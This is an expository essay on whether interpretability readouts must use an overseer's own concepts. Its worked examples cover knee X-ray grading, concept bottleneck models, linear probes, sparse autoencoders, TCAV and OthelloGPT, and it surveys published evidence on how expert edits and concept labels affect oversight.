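# Does interpretability output need to be in the overseer's own concepts to help oversight?

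## What an explanation in the overseer's concepts is

Interpretability is the study of how machine learning systems arrive at their outputs and how to design systems whose decisions people can understand. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the purpose of interpretability is to let human operators oversee a system by making sure it works as intended and getting an explanation when it does something unexpected. An overseer is the person or AI that checks a model's behaviour and can accept, reject or correct it.

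*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) treats a system as interpretable when people can get an account of it in terms they understand. A concept is a category for sorting cases, such as "bone spur". The definition leaves open whether the overseer must already have the concept behind a term or only be able to learn it. It also leaves open whether someone needs to understand the terms at all to catch a model's mistakes.

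*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) opens with a radiologist looking at a knee X-ray that a model has already graded for osteoarthritis. The example is convenient because the grade has an official meaning. The Kellgren–Lawrence scale runs from 0 to 4, and *Association between alcohol consumption and osteoarthritis prevalence in Korea* lists its definitions. Grade 2 means definite osteophytes (bone spurs) and possibly a narrowed joint space. Grade 3 means moderate osteophytes, definite narrowing and some sclerosis (hardening of the bone). Grade 4 adds marked narrowing and deformed bone ends.

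The model outputs a grade of 3. The radiologist can't tell whether that is right just by comparing it with her own reading, because experts also disagree with each other, especially at grades 1 and 2 (*VL-OrdinalFormer*, 2026). In *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided system for knee osteoarthritis assessment* (Smolle, Goetz and colleagues, 2022), three board-certified orthopaedic surgeons graded 115 knees unaided, and their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

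So she may want something besides the grade. She might get a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that influenced the output. One common method, SHAP, divides the image into patches, hides some of them, and assigns each patch a share of the resulting change in the output. She might get a list of named findings, like the report Smolle and colleagues gave their surgeons, with separate grades for osteophytes, narrowing and sclerosis. Or she might get an unlabelled feature, such as a notice that internal pattern number 4,817 is strongly active, perhaps with other X-rays that activate it.

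The overseer might also get a single risk score. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* describes a model that forecasts knee replacement from X-rays and routine clinical data. Its developers deliberately left out the Kellgren–Lawrence grade so that the model would not depend on expert assessment. Or she might get a paragraph of text. The captions in *Application Of Vision-Language Models For Assessing Osteoarthritis Disease Severity* (2024) describe each compartment of the knee ("mild joint space narrowing", "mild osteophytes, mild sclerosis") and can end with an overall verdict.

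### Where the readouts come from

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, the activations, and passes it to the next. In MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports, each list holds 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually treat such a list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and look for directions that correspond to concepts, so that moving along one means, for example, "more bone spur". The idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, caution that the hypothesis may fail on inputs far from the training data.

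The simplest tool for reading a direction is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations. They collect X-rays that radiologists have marked for bone spurs, run the model on them, record the activations h, and fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 when a spur is present and near 0 when it is absent. Here w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1.

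In a toy model with only two activations, a probe might have w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. An X-ray with h = (2, 1) gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the probe's output indicates a probable spur. An X-ray with h = (0.5, 1.5) gives −1.75, and the sigmoid of that is about 0.15. But h = (4, 4) also gives exactly 1, and therefore 0.73, even though it is far from (2, 1), because the probe's output depends only on the component of h along w. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model.

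A probe needs someone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. Its starting point is the observation that networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, with only a few in play at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) accordingly models each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives, with h again for the activations, the encoder computes

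c = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and c has many more entries than h. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as W_dec·c + b_dec. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and, in the classic version, also the total size of the entries in c, which pushes most of them to zero. If only entries 12 and 907 are active, at 3 and 0.5, then the activation is roughly three times direction 12 plus half of direction 907, on top of the fixed offset b_dec. Each of these directions is a feature.

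This procedure doesn't refer to bone spurs or anything else a radiologist would name. Features are labelled only afterwards, and often not at all. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2. For nearly every feature, they had GPT-4o write a description from 50 examples, some that strongly activated the feature and some that did not. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to predict the feature's activity on new examples.

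Most features in this SAE have no good label. Only 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and 46% scored below 0.5, the paper's cutoff for chance. The good labels included chest tube placement or removal and the use of the word "however", which is less useful to a clinician. Seventeen features shared one vague description about comparing current and prior images. GPT-4o was given only the text that accompanied the X-rays because it reads chest images unreliably, so a feature that responds to something visible but unreported had little chance of a good label.

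### What the overseer is trying to do

Which of these readouts is any use depends on the job, and an overseer has at least four.

One part of oversight is noticing an error, such as suspecting that this grade 3 should be a 2. A list of findings can help if it conflicts with the grade. For example, "no joint space narrowing" contradicts the scale's definition of a 3. A bare confidence score can also help if a low number leads the radiologist to recheck the image.

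Finding the cause takes more. The model may have mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, or it may have responded to something unrelated to the knee. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used SHAP on a chest X-ray classifier and found that it relied partly on pacemakers to predict an enlarged heart. A pacemaker is a spurious cue here because it correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. The study also found classifiers that did better on X-rays with the lungs blacked out than on X-rays that showed only the lungs. In that case, the heat maps highlighted areas near the image border for no reason the researchers could identify.

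The radiologist can overrule a single grade without any explanation, but to stop the model from repeating the mistake, someone has to change its training data, its weights or its internal values. Lee and colleagues argue that this kind of debugging needs a component that stays the same across contexts and has predictable effects when altered, and that many proposed features don't meet these requirements.

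An overseer also has to decide when to rely on the model, and this decision covers a whole class of cases. The hospital might accept the model's grade for plainly healthy knees and have a person reread the doubtful ones. A long record of accuracy may help more with this decision than any explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance both run without explanations, either because errors do little harm or because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the system.

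Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between repairing known failures, detecting faulty mechanisms behind plausible outputs, and predicting unseen failures. They match each purpose with a standard (claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive), and none of the four families of methods they rate, which include probes and SAEs, meets all three.

### Three things "in the overseer's concepts" can mean

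Suppose the readout includes the line "osteophytes: moderate". This is in the radiologist's concepts in the weakest sense, because she knows the word. She will probably make the stronger assumption that the label applies to the same knees she would apply it to. If she treats the line as a reason for the grade, she is also assuming that the model uses the concept as she would, so that the grade would have been lower without the osteophytes.

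A system may not apply a familiar word to the same cases the overseer would. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a system that grades osteophytes at four sites in the knee before it assigns an overall grade. The paper measures agreement with human labels by kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 75 held-out images per site, kappa was 0.58 at the inner end of the thigh bone and 0.10 at the outer end, yet the report would use the same word for both. The outer site had scored highest of the four on the validation data, at 0.67, so a developer who checked only that data would have trusted the worst label most. Seventy-five images is a small sample, but noise alone would not easily explain so large a gap.

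Agreement also depends on which cases one checks. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article could then mean "doctor" or "male", and finding out which requires a kind of sentence that is not in the training data. The difference matters because only the first reading implies that the model infers gender from profession.

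A label can match the expert's cases perfectly and still have no bearing on the model's answer. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on an ordinary model that grades knee X-rays, and the probes' readings correlated at 0.72 with radiologists' findings. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts named findings first and computes the grade from those alone, reached 0.84. They stress that such accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for interpretation. Bone spurs (osteophytes) and joint-space narrowing tend to occur together, so a model could carry accurate information about spurs in its activations and compute the grade entirely from the joint space. A radiologist who saw "large osteophytes" beside a grade 4, and recognised the supposed spur as an artefact, would then lower the grade even though the spur had played no part in it.

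Removing a concept and checking how the answer changes tests whether a system uses that concept. *Knee-xRAI* did this by withholding the evidence on joint space narrowing. The share of true grade 4 knees that the system recognised fell from 88% to 0%, and the share for grade 3 fell from 76% to 19%. This is fairly strong evidence that the system uses the concept, and in the direction a radiologist would expect from the definitions. But the experiment was easy because the system handles narrowing in a separate module. With a probe on an ordinary model, as Koh and colleagues note, it is unclear how to change the activations to alter only that concept.

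A heat map is hard to classify here because it contains no concept. It marks a place in the image, and the radiologist supplies the concept herself. In an example from Sourget and colleagues, a heat map of an eye image highlighted the optic disc, which clinicians examine for glaucoma. Clinicians look at the ratio of the cup to the disc, but other tests suggested that the model might be responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of the disease on its own.

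The three senses can also diverge in the other direction. An unlabelled feature might track joint space narrowing exactly and drive the grade, but the radiologist would learn nothing from it until somebody told her what it tracked.

### Who does the testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation puts real experts on the real task, or on a shortened version of it, and measures whether they do it better. The study by Smolle and colleagues comes close. With the software's report in front of them, the surgeons' agreement on the grade rose from 0.39 to 0.78, and their accuracy in diagnosing osteoarthritis from 0.76 to 0.82. Three people who read the same report will tend to agree more whatever it contains, so the accuracy figure is the more telling one. Even that does not isolate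 the value of the named findings, because the report always came with a proposed grade, and no surgeon saw the grade by itself. (Some of the authors work for the company behind the software.)

Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, or saying what would have to change for the output to change. This is cheaper and allows larger samples. But someone with no medical training could learn to predict the grade from a list of findings without knowing whether the findings were correct. A good result is therefore evidence that people can follow the explanation, but little evidence that the explanation is true.

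Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a proxy. For *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two vision models using CT and MRI images. A vision-language model described the 100 most coherent features from each vision model, and a separate instance of it tried to pick the true description out of five. It succeeded for 83 features of one vision model and 70 of the other, compared with 20 expected by chance. No clinician took part, and the paper names expert evaluation as a key next step.

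Their control shows how a proxy can mislead. On an untrained network with random weights, some SAEs rebuilt the activations about as faithfully as on the trained networks, but the results were far less useful for recognising anatomy. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes a related point about language models in its title. Doshi-Velez and Kim would reserve evaluation by proxy mainly for methods already validated in experiments with people, for immature methods, and for cases where such experiments would be unethical. In practice, proxies often come first. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of work on language models, reports that researchers rarely carry out application-grounded evaluation because it takes so long and applies to only one use.

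That leaves room for four different views of what an overseer needs. The first is that explanations must use the expert's own concepts, because she can check those against the image and correct them. The second is that the overseer should learn the machine's concepts, because a capable model may sort cases into categories that experts have no words for yet. The third is that a readout only has to work, so an unexplained score is good enough if it reliably flags bad grades. The fourth is that a second model should translate activations into ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder, for example, turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text.

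## The view that explanations must use the expert's concepts

The argument for using the expert's concepts is that an overseer can correct only what she can check independently, so a model should expose quantities she already knows how to judge. Suppose a model gives a knee a grade of 3 and a radiologist thinks it should be a 2. The grade alone does not help settle the disagreement, and neither does a report that pattern 4,817 is active, because it gives her nothing to look for. But if the model reports a large bone spur on the inner side of the knee, she can look for it. What she finds is independent evidence, because she learned to recognise spurs without the model.

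The case is strongest when the parts of a judgement are easier to judge than the whole. Koh and colleagues note that people may find it easier to identify the colour of a bird's wing than its exact species. In the melanoma example from *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a clinician can verify whether a skin image shows streaks and whether streaks raise the predicted probability of melanoma, as they should. It is less clear whether knee grading fits this pattern. In the dataset that Koh and colleagues used, two radiologists graded each X-ray but only one recorded the bone spurs, so we can't tell from the data whether experts agree more about spurs than about grades.

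In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Been Kim, then a researcher at Google Brain, argued that familiar concepts can also expose a model's bad reasons. A doctor who uses a model to find cancer in cell images would want to know whether it responds to fused glands, which doctors look for themselves, or to a bluish colour artefact. Kim said that medical experts often don't want to be given concepts because they already have their own list. She didn't think people need to understand a model completely, and compared it to a chainsaw, which they can use safely by following the warnings in the manual. But she also wanted people to confirm that the model reflects useful human knowledge, which a tool that only prints warnings wouldn't let them do.

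### Building the concepts into the model

Koh and colleagues named the concept bottleneck model (CBM) in 2020. The idea was older, but ordinary networks had surpassed early versions in accuracy. In a CBM, a concept encoder g first turns the input x, such as an X-ray, into a short list of concept values, c = g(x), with one entry for each finding the developers chose. A task predictor f then computes the answer from that list alone, y = f(c).

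Training requires X-rays that experts have labelled with the findings and the grade. Developers can take an ordinary network, resize one layer to one entry per concept, and penalise the network when an entry differs from the expert's label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts.

In independent training, g learns to predict the radiologist's findings from the X-ray, and f separately learns to predict the grade from the radiologist's findings. The parts meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g comes first and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included, so it can learn to discount a finding that g predicts badly. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

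(error in y) + λ × (sum of the errors in c).

A large λ keeps the entries close to the experts' labels. With a small λ, training can shift the entries towards whatever predicts the grade best, and as λ approaches zero the CBM becomes an ordinary network with one narrow layer.

A concept edit replaces an entry in the list with the overseer's own value and runs f again. Suppose that f is a small linear predictor of severe osteoarthritis:

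score = 1.5 × spur + 2 × narrowing + 1 × sclerosis − 2.1.

The model outputs "severe" if the score is above zero, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. For one X-ray, g gives 0.9 for a spur, 0.4 for narrowing and 0.2 for sclerosis. The score is 1.35 + 0.8 + 0.2 − 2.1 = 0.25, so the output is "severe". The table shows what happens if the radiologist sets the value for either sclerosis or the spur to zero.

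| | Spur | Narrowing | Sclerosis | Score | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | severe |
| Sclerosis set to 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.51 | severe |
| Spur set to 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.10 | 0.25 | not severe |

If the supposed spur is an artefact, she can change the grade with one edit. She doesn't have to dispute the grade itself, because f recomputes it from her correction.

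The edit changes a number in the model, so the concept doesn't have to cause the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for swelling could still improve the predicted grade. But a radiologist can only edit findings on the list. Koh and colleagues dropped eight findings, including cysts, because at least 95% of the X-rays in the training data didn't show them, so a radiologist who saw a cyst would have had no entry to change.

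### What happened when an oracle made the edits

Koh and colleagues tested their models on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten findings as concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They merged the two lowest knee grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. The root mean square error was 0.42 grades for the jointly and sequentially trained CBMs and 0.44 for an ordinary network. The sequential model also matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the CBMs did worse than the ordinary network, which misidentified 17.5% of them. The jointly trained CBM misidentified 19.9%, and the other two CBMs about 24%. This difference makes sense because radiologists use these same findings to assign the knee grade, while nobody defines a bird species by 112 yes-or-no questions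 about its appearance.

Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted findings with the true ones, in a fixed order chosen using separate data. After two replacements, the error in the knee grade fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. An oracle, in effect a program that looks up the recorded label, supplied every true value, and no clinician took part. The experiment therefore measures how much correct values improve the model's predictions, not whether a radiologist would notice which value was wrong or enter the right one. Koh and colleagues call for more careful human studies, and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) is one of the later studies that put people in the oracle's place.

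The knee labels give another reason for caution. The dataset's creators recorded most of the findings only for participants who had reached at least grade 2 in one knee at some point, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A zero in the "true" labels can therefore reveal something about the grade that no radiologist could get from the X-ray.

Edits helped some models more than others, even when the models were about equally accurate without them. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small nonlinear network used for f with a linear formula, accuracy stayed about the same but edits helped less, and they couldn't explain why. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others without edits but the best once the oracle had replaced all ten findings, probably because its f had been trained on true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 even got slightly worse when it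 was given the true values. A developer who wants a model that experts can correct therefore has to test how well edits work, because accuracy without edits isn't enough to choose by.

Even without edits, CBMs made fewer errors than an ordinary network when backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the CBMs got 48% to 50% wrong. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training. This made the background less useful for predicting the attribute than for predicting the species. The researchers don't expect every set of concepts to offer this protection.

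### How good the expert has to be

Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the oracle with a simulated expert who makes mistakes. They used pictures of two types of fictional robot, generated from a known rule. Anyone can check a robot's body parts but can't easily tell its type. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A CBM with the right concepts started at 84.5% and reached 92.0% when an oracle corrected all the uncertain concepts.

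The simulated expert was right about each concept 80% of the time. With at most one edit per robot, accuracy rose to 88.6%, about the same as the ordinary network's. When the expert went through all the uncertain concepts, accuracy fell to 86.0% because the later edits introduced new errors. So the advantage of checkable concepts can disappear if the expert misjudges one in five of them.

The value of an expert's corrections also depends on which concepts she gets wrong. A language model that looked at the robots was about as accurate overall as the simulated expert, but its edits recovered only 11% of the possible gain, compared with 42% for the expert. Most of its errors were about whether a robot had knees. The CBM's own encoder did no better than chance on that concept, so that concept needed correcting most often. An overseer is most useful when she is good at the concepts that the model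 she oversees is bad at, and her average accuracy doesn't show whether she is.

The other check, whether a concept pushes the answer in a sensible direction, can also backfire. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a practitioner who forbids the model to count knees as evidence against one of the types, a plausible but wrong rule. Accuracy before edits went up because the model no longer relied on a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 percentage points, instead of about 8. Someone who looked only at accuracy before edits would have approved the change.

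Experts rarely have time to check every concept, so someone has to decide which ones they see first. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, approximated f with a sum of small decision trees and used the trees to rank concepts for checking. In one example, a restaurant reviewer praised the food and service but wished the music had been quieter. The model predicted five stars instead of four because it gave too much weight to "Customer Expectations", which the review didn't mention. The trees ranked that concept among the three most important to check, and a single edit corrected the rating. On a small set of misclassified reviews and news articles, ranking concepts with a linear f worked worse than picking them at random. This is a difficulty for CBMs, because developers often choose a linear f so that people can read it.

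### Asking a finished model about a concept

Organisations already use many models without a bottleneck, and Kim doubted in the interview that they would replace these models to gain interpretability. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore designed a method for finished models, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user defines a concept by choosing examples of it, so a doctor might define fused glands by collecting 20 images that show them.

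A linear probe then learns to tell the activations for these images from the activations for random ones. The direction that points from "absent" to "present", at right angles to the probe's boundary and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v. To find out whether the concept also matters to the answer, TCAV measures how the model's score for a class, z, changes when the activations h move a tiny step ε along v:

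S = lim (ε → 0) [z(h + εv) − z(h)] / ε = ∇z(h) · v.

Here ∇z(h) lists how steeply the score rises with each activation. A bone-spur probe with weights (1.5, −1) has v ≈ (0.83, −0.55). If the "severe" score for an X-ray has slopes (0.5, 0.1), then S ≈ 0.42 − 0.06 = 0.36. S is positive, so moving the activations slightly towards "bone spur" makes "severe" more likely.

The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 images of severe knees, the score is 0.8. The score counts only the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive influence on every image scores higher than one with a large positive influence on most of them. Even a random collection of images produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues retrain the probe, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard a concept if its scores don't differ significantly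 from 0.5.

The TCAV paper tested the method on networks whose behaviour the researchers could control. The training pictures showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into the image, and the caption was wrong more often for some networks than for others. Removing the captions gave an estimate of how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores followed this estimate closely. When 50 online workers judged the same question from heat maps, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The workers never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment is evidence against heat maps but doesn't show whether people would do better with TCAV.

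The team also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this finding less weight. This is close to the benefit that supporters of the view expect, because an expert recognised a concept, knew it was out of place, and could connect it to a real pattern of errors. However, TCAV gave her no way to make the change.

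### Whose concepts?

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that it is too loose to let "the expert" mean any competent radiologist. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but a patient won't understand it. They define the goal as learning a representation that lets a machine communicate with a specific human stakeholder. On this definition, a readout can be interpretable only to particular people, not in general.

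Their test for a shared concept is whether a person can transfer her names to the machine's values. Imagine that she has a set of knobs, one for each of her own concepts, and can watch the machine's values as she turns them. If she can work out which value belongs to which knob, she can give both the same name. In the simplest case, where each knob turns without moving the others, they call the representation aligned if every machine value M_j that she is supposed to read has the form

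M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j).

Here G_π(j) is the one human concept that belongs to M_j, N_j is random noise, and μ_j is a function that, averaged over the noise, either always rises or always falls as the concept increases. A value equal to twice the joint-space narrowing plus 0.3 passes. The sum of narrowing and bone spurs fails because it depends on two concepts. A value that rises up to moderate narrowing and then falls also fails, since the same number could mean mild or severe narrowing.

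Marconato and colleagues don't claim that perfect alignment is necessary, since people communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently, and only the concepts that appear in an explanation have to match. They don't claim it is sufficient either, because the person may be inattentive or overloaded. These concessions considerably weaken the "must" in the view, leaving the claim that large mismatches severely hamper communication. The framework takes the person's vocabulary as given, so it doesn't consider that she might learn a new concept from the machine.

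Under this definition, labels from online workers or language models can't guarantee a match with a particular overseer's concepts. In the bird dataset, for example, some workers called a belly red and others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues settled such disagreements by majority vote within each species, which reduces noise but yields labels that may not match any one person's use of the words. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on generic labels first, then adjusting the model with a small number of labels from the person who will use it. They leave open how to tell whether the result matches that person's concepts without a full set of their labels.

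### The price, and concepts from language models

Labels are expensive even without this personalization. Skirzyński and colleagues note that using m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m. Partly for this reason, researchers keep reusing the same few datasets. Of 123 papers on CBMs since 2020, 72 used the bird photographs, where correcting a concept has no clear practical consequences. Koh and colleagues argue that the extra cost can be small in medicine, where a doctor has to look at the image anyway and a new training example may require an invasive procedure.

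A language model can write the list instead, which takes less human work. In the label-free CBM of 2023, GPT-3 proposed concepts for each class from the class name alone, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, labelled the images by scoring how well each one matched each concept. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 74% accuracy for this method on the birds, compared with about 70% for two standard CBMs, but warns that the generated concepts may not match the human annotators' vocabulary, which makes them less reliable for expert edits. The reported accuracy also varies a good deal. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) lists the label-free method at 59% on the same birds, and cautions that differences in image encoders and concept lists limit such comparisons.

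The loss of accuracy is no longer a strong objection in itself. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared CBMs that used generated concepts with a plain linear classifier on the same image features. On a set of 100 object classes, the classifier scored 91.3% and the CBM 82.3%, or 85.5% when trained to imitate the classifier. With the best image encoder, the CBM scored 96.1% and the classifier 96.6%. The gap stayed large on pictures of places with the older encoder, where the CBM scored 35.4% and the classifier 47.3%.

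But high accuracy doesn't show that the answers depend on what the concepts mean. Tapli and colleagues replaced the generated list with random strings such as "yeoxs" and then with terms from Roman law, and linear CBMs still scored above 85% on the 100 object classes. In a linear CBM, one matrix W_c turns the image features h into concept values, and a second matrix W_f turns those into an answer. The result, W_f(W_c·h), equals W·h for a single matrix W = W_f·W_c, so with a long enough list, training can arrive at much the same W whatever the entries are called. An expert who read "jurisprudentes" beside a picture of a dog would notice that something was wrong, but a plausible list of dog features could be just as irrelevant to the answer. Adding a nonlinear step to the encoder largely fixed this, and irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

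Skirzyński and colleagues found a more serious problem with automatic lists. On the robots, a CBM whose concepts came from a language model scored 72.7%, and correcting its uncertain concepts with the true values lowered the score to 64.1%. They attribute the fall to leakage, meaning that the concept values carried information about the answer beyond what the concept names described, and editing a value erased that information. This weakens automatic lists as a defence of the view, because familiar labels were meant to let experts make corrections.

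Cagliyan and colleagues do not use a list of concepts. An image-and-text model writes several captions for each picture, a program removes the class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. An overseer can compare every phrase with the picture. The method reached 77% accuracy on the birds and 94% on dishes of food, but its 84% on flowers was well below the 94% to 99% of other CBMs. To test edits, they took the 20 most frequently misclassified classes in each of three datasets and added one typical phrase for the correct class to every caption. Accuracy on the birds rose from 42% to 56%. However, they chose the phrase based on the correct answer rather than the picture, so it worked more like a hint than an expert's correction.

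Concept lists that people write also have gaps. In another version of the robot experiment, the concepts covered only the six types of foot that annotators would have seen in the training sample, while 40% of the test robots had other types. Even with every concept corrected, the CBM classified only 77% of the robots with other foot types correctly, compared with 92% of the rest, and its overall accuracy stayed about 2 points below the ordinary network's. Three newer designs that let extra image information through to the predictor didn't beat the ordinary network either.

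The results look very different when the concepts cover the whole task. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks, and let the models pass uncertain boards to a person. At a required accuracy of 99%, an ordinary network could decide 3% of the boards by itself, while a concept bottleneck model (CBM) could decide 80%. The CBM's share rose to 84% when a person verified up to three concepts on each board it had passed to them. Few tasks that need an overseer have such complete rules, though knee grading comes fairly close.

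## The view that overseers should learn the machine's concepts

Missing concepts lowered accuracy in the robot experiments, but a developer could have fixed that by adding a few more types of foot to the list. The list is harder to fix when the model relies on something experts have no word for. Suppose a model that forecasts knee replacement recognises a bone texture that radiologists have never described. A readout limited to their vocabulary would either leave the texture out or report it as the nearest known finding, such as sclerosis. If it reported sclerosis, the radiologist would look for hardened bone, find none, and wrongly correct the model.

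Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect such mismatches to grow as models improve. (Kim also helped develop TCAV, which starts from the user's own concepts.) They want people to learn more of the concepts that machines have and people lack. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it followed a general pattern that nobody has yet identified.

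Hewitt and colleagues expect differences even where human and machine concepts seem to overlap. OpenAI researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would mark the word "sentiment" with an M for "machine", as a reminder that the neuron probably departs from human sentiment in ways nobody has identified. They argue that researchers like finding human-like things in networks, and that a familiar label encourages them to stop looking.

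They assume, rather than show, that people and machines conceptualise the world differently. The paper's title is also stronger than their argument, since they concede that ordinary language could perhaps describe any machine concept, if only at length. They argue that long descriptions get in the way, because someone who had to explain what a house is every time couldn't go on to form the word "houseboat". The paper therefore contains two proposals, that overseers should learn new concepts and that they need new words for them. These are separate, because a person can learn a concept without a name for it, or use a word without understanding it.

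### A board without black and white

In a small, well-studied case, researchers looked for the wrong concept in a network that plays Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they enclose. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer network trained on lists of moves to predict which moves are legal next. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) nevertheless found the state of the board in its activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did poorly, however, and reading the board well required nonlinear probes.

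In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75.0% for linear probes for black and white and 61.8% for guessing the most common state of each square.

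The gap can be explained algebraically. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when s × t = +1. If the network has a direction for s, a higher value along it indicates a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's. A linear probe gives that direction one fixed weight, so the two cases cancel out, whereas a nonlinear probe can compute s × t, and it reached 98.7%.

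Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses the concept. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations. The network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, down from 2.72 without the edit.

This supports the claim that the obvious human concept can be the wrong one to look for. It supports the claim about vocabulary much less, since anyone can learn the better concept from one sentence of ordinary English. Edits based on the nonlinear probe for colours also worked, leaving only 0.12 errors, though they took several rounds of optimisation instead of a single addition. The better concept didn't explain everything the network did. Late in the game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network probably has some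 other way of finding them.

### Training a new word into a language model

In a language model, each word or piece of a word has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model looks up before doing anything else. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word w to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, E_w:

minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y_c, y_r).

Here x is a prompt that contains the new word, y_c is a response that shows the desired concept, and y_r is one that doesn't. The loss L falls as y_c becomes more probable relative to y_r. All the other numbers in the model stay frozen, so the model processes prompts without the new word exactly as before.

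The length experiment replaced "ensure" with the new word in prompts such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". On held-out prompts, Google's Gemma model never met the length limits with "ensure", but many of its responses did with the new word.

In the diversity experiment, a stronger model wrote several different responses to the same request, seeing its earlier ones each time. The researchers trained the new word on pairs of consecutive responses, with the later one marked as preferred. They tested it by having Gemma guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten attempts 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even in 100 attempts. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

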